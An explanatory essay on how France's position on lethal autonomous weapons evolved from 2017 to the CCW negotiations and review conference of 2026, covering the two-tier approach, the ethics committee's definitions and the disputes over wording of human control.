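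None of France's specific conditions is on the list, so each government can decide for itself how much interaction is enough. France nevertheless interpreted the principles as a prohibition, arguing in its 2021 working paper that fully autonomous weapons would be contrary to those on human responsibility, human-machine interaction and accountability. The argument is strongest for accountability, because that principle refers to a responsible chain of human command and control, and a weapon under nobody's command is outside any such chain.

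France also made its own promise firmer. In 2017 it had said only that it would not deploy LAWS unless they could comply with IHL. Florence Parly dropped that condition in a speech at Saclay on 5 April 2019 and said that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day".

### The ethics opinion of 2021

In January 2020 Parly asked the Defence Ethics Committee, an independent advisory body, for an opinion on autonomous lethal weapons. The committee replied on 29 April 2021 with its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, which separates two kinds of weapon that earlier French papers had not clearly told apart.

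The committee defined a LAWS as a lethal system programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond the framework for its use. Such a system can also compute decisions and act on them without the human command assessing the situation. The committee wanted France to refuse to use, manufacture or export these systems.

A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) stays under human command. After assessing the situation, the command can, under its own responsibility, assign the system identification, classification, interception and engagement tasks within limits of time and space. The system must also have technical safeguards or design features that prevent failures and misuse, and that keep the command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and report.

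The committee excluded simple mechanisms from both categories. Its examples are a naval mine that detects a warship and a missile's proximity fuze, which each link one main sensor to one reaction. An artillery shell with heat and radar sensors is more complicated, but might still count as automated.

France should contemplate designing and using PALWS, the committee advised, only with guarantees under five headings: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. The guidelines on command are the most concrete:

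- For every mission the command sets a framework, with the target, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement.
- The system never has the capacity to leave that framework unless the chain of command intervenes.
- Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it.
- In an urgent situation, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework.
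- One PALWS may not give another a mission outside the initial framework without prior validation.

This is recognisably France's 2018 position that humans should validate missions and make any changes to them. The limits on time and space are new. They help with the drone that searches a district for six hours, since a commander would have to specify both the district and the duration. But the committee set no maximum, so a commander could still choose a very long search.

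The guidelines do not require a permanent communication link, but they clarify that a weapon must stay within its original framework while out of contact, because nobody can validate a new one for it. France's August 2018 statement had accepted intermittent links without stating this restriction.

On other points the committee was more lenient. The French government had recommended in 2019 that systems not do any learning that affects critical functions during a mission, but the committee asked only for clear conditions on such learning. It wanted emergency deactivation systems "if necessary". It also conceded that overriding a system's specifications might, in exceptional cases, bring an advantage that commanders would find acceptable. Unless a human approves the override, that is hard to reconcile with the rule that a PALWS must never be able to leave its framework.

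### Two tiers

In September 2021, France presented the distinction between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons in Geneva, in working paper CCW/GGE.1/2021/WP.4. France proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous ones, arguing that they could give no lasting assurance of compliance with IHL. For partially autonomous ones, states would adopt national measures, including legal reviews throughout the life cycle, strict testing, safeguards against misuse, training, and a chain of responsibility and command. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach because it prohibits some weapons and regulates the rest.

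Three years later France went into more detail. France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, explains what human control requires and attaches a draft outline for an agreement by France and six other European states. The French wording changed along the way:

| Subject | Paper and statement of August 2018 | Working paper of 2021 | Submission of 2024 |
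|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and missions | Humans "always" validate them | Humans "always define and validate" them, with "a precise framework" for the mission | The same, with limits of time, space and objectives |
| Changes to the mission | Only humans make them | None to the framework without human validation | Humans approve any "substantial modification" |
| Communication link | A link, which may be intermittent | No mention | No mention, but humans can monitor the system during deployment |
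| Use of force | Humans decide on the "ultimate" use | Humans make "critical decisions" | The same, using their judgement about IHL |

France and Germany had used the phrase "sufficient human control" before the 2018 working paper, in their proposal for a political declaration. In 2021 France applied it to the whole life cycle of a partially autonomous weapon and said that control is sufficient, in particular, if humans set the rules and the mission framework and make the critical decisions. The 2024 submission adds that people must know enough about the potential target, the weapon and the context to ensure that force is lawful. This requirement largely restores an idea from the Franco-German proposal, and it is more useful than the word "sufficient" alone because an investigator can ask what an officer knew.

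France loosened its position when it moved from "ultimate" to "critical" decisions, because a critical decision does not have to be the last one before the weapon fires. Its 2024 submission partly corrected this by connecting critical decisions to judgements about distinction, proportionality and precaution. Those judgements depend on who is near the target, so an officer needs recent information to make them well, but the submission does not say how recent.

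The 2024 text is clearly weaker than France's 2018 position only on mission changes. It requires only that a human approve changes, and only substantial ones. If a drone shifts its search area by 200 metres to follow a convoy, its operators could reasonably disagree about whether the shift needed their approval.

### Does the French ban prohibit anything?

French documents support much of the case against the first tier. The Defence Ethics Committee observed that the official definition refers to "an extreme level", with no subordination or human control, and to systems that do not yet exist. It also noted that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed that ability. If they are right, no weapon could ever fall under the ban. That conclusion goes too far, because people can write software that revises its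 own targeting rules in ways they do not foresee. Still, a government gives up very little when it promises never to build a weapon that no commander wants.

Two members of the French parliament, Gouttefarde and Ganay, had preferred a broader definition. Their fact-finding report of July 2020 described LAWS as weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. A drone that finds and attacks tanks within an approved mission would be a LAWS under that definition, but the committee would class it as a PALWS, which France may build. The two members also noted that major military powers, including France, favoured a restrictive definition, while most campaigners favoured a broad one.

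France's advisory committee considered LAWS possible in the medium term, and thought that terrorist groups or certain states might seek them regardless of the effects on civilians or even their own troops. It also insisted that the distinction between LAWS and PALWS cannot depend on proper use alone, so a government could not avoid the ban merely by promising to use a weapon properly. In its *Working Paper* (2024) for the CCW's annual meeting that November, France argued that other autonomous weapons pose challenges "of a different nature", which call for national measures rather than a ban.

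These answers show that the ban has some purpose, but also that the French plan relies almost entirely on its second tier, which covers most of the weapons that armies are building. Each government would write and apply its own measures for that tier, so the plan's strength would depend on the common rules behind them.

The outline attached to the submission of 2024 goes some way towards supplying them. It covers any system that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. That is close to the definition of the two French parliamentarians and far from the one France brought to Geneva in its early papers. The outline would prohibit four kinds of LAWS:

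- those that are inherently indiscriminate
- those whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control as IHL requires
- those that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering
- those that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command"

The first three mostly restate existing law, and the outline acknowledges that weapons that cannot comply with IHL are already effectively prohibited. Only the last adds much, and the word "completely" limits its scope. In its paper that November, France again described the weapons to ban simply as those that act "without any form of human subordination".

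The larger change in 2024 was that France supported negotiating an additional protocol to the CCW, which would bind the states that joined it. In 2017 and 2018, France had promoted a non-binding declaration.

### The draft text, 2024–2026

By then the group had a mandate to formulate, by the end of 2026, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. In 2025 the debate on human control centred on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 42 states noted growing convergence around this phrase. France also joined ten other European governments in a paper on the "human element", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental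 Experts*.

By 2025 France openly supported negotiation. It was one of the 44 states that offered, in Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), to start negotiating from the chair's draft. By September 2026, 76 states had taken this position, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That was a majority of the parties, but the group still needed consensus.

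The chair circulated a draft final report in July 2026. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) welcomed the draft's requirement of human judgement and control, and identified four sub-paragraphs as practical guidance for operations. It also drew attention to a requirement that the functioning of LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In 2018, by contrast, France had ranked the operator's ability to assess and control a system above the system's predictability.

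Delegations then met from 31 August to 4 September, and during the negotiations the phrase became "control and human judgment", without "human" before "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. On the last day, according to that meeting's transcript, Turkey said it did not think the phrase required constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, or ruled out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This is much like the looser reading of France's 2018 conditions, in which a person approves the mission and the weapon carries it out.

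The same transcript shows how far the group had moved from France's original definition. In den Bosch explained that the description of LAWS depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. It covers a system that decides which objects to attack within a category of targets chosen by people. It does not cover a system used against a specific group of targets that personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The artillery shell is probably covered, since it can attack any armoured vehicle in its search area.

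The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The chair gives the date as Friday 4 September, but Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. The dates may differ because In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", which lets a meeting run past its official end.

France gave its assessment the following week, at a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records that the French delegate praised the report for confirming the two-tier approach and reaffirming that humans exercise control over autonomous systems. The delegate then listed what was missing:

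- legal reviews of systems that have undergone modification
- limits on a system's ability to modify the parameters of its mission
- the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations
- the practical implementation of accountability

France had made the second point in August 2018, and eight years later it still had not persuaded the group to adopt it.

Other governments also regretted the concessions made to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted that some of the guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice was missing. Italy welcomed the recognition that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control leaves room for the life-cycle view. The United States, which had argued against the term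 "human control" in 2018, called the paragraphs on control and human judgment "critical advances". Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions.

### The review conference of November 2026

The report left the next step to the review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, but would work towards any mandate that had consensus. Nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States and others opposed a specific mandate for such negotiations. The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday.

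*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two accounts of the result that differ in tone, a news report and a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry. According to the news report, diplomats failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing. The ministry announced "a significant step forward" because states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of LAWS. A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, which gave the ministry some reason to welcome the result. The two accounts are compatible if states are to draft a text without having decided whether it will be binding.

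This goes further than the political declaration France sought in 2018 but falls short of the protocol it had supported since 2024. The drafting also gives France another chance to propose limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission.
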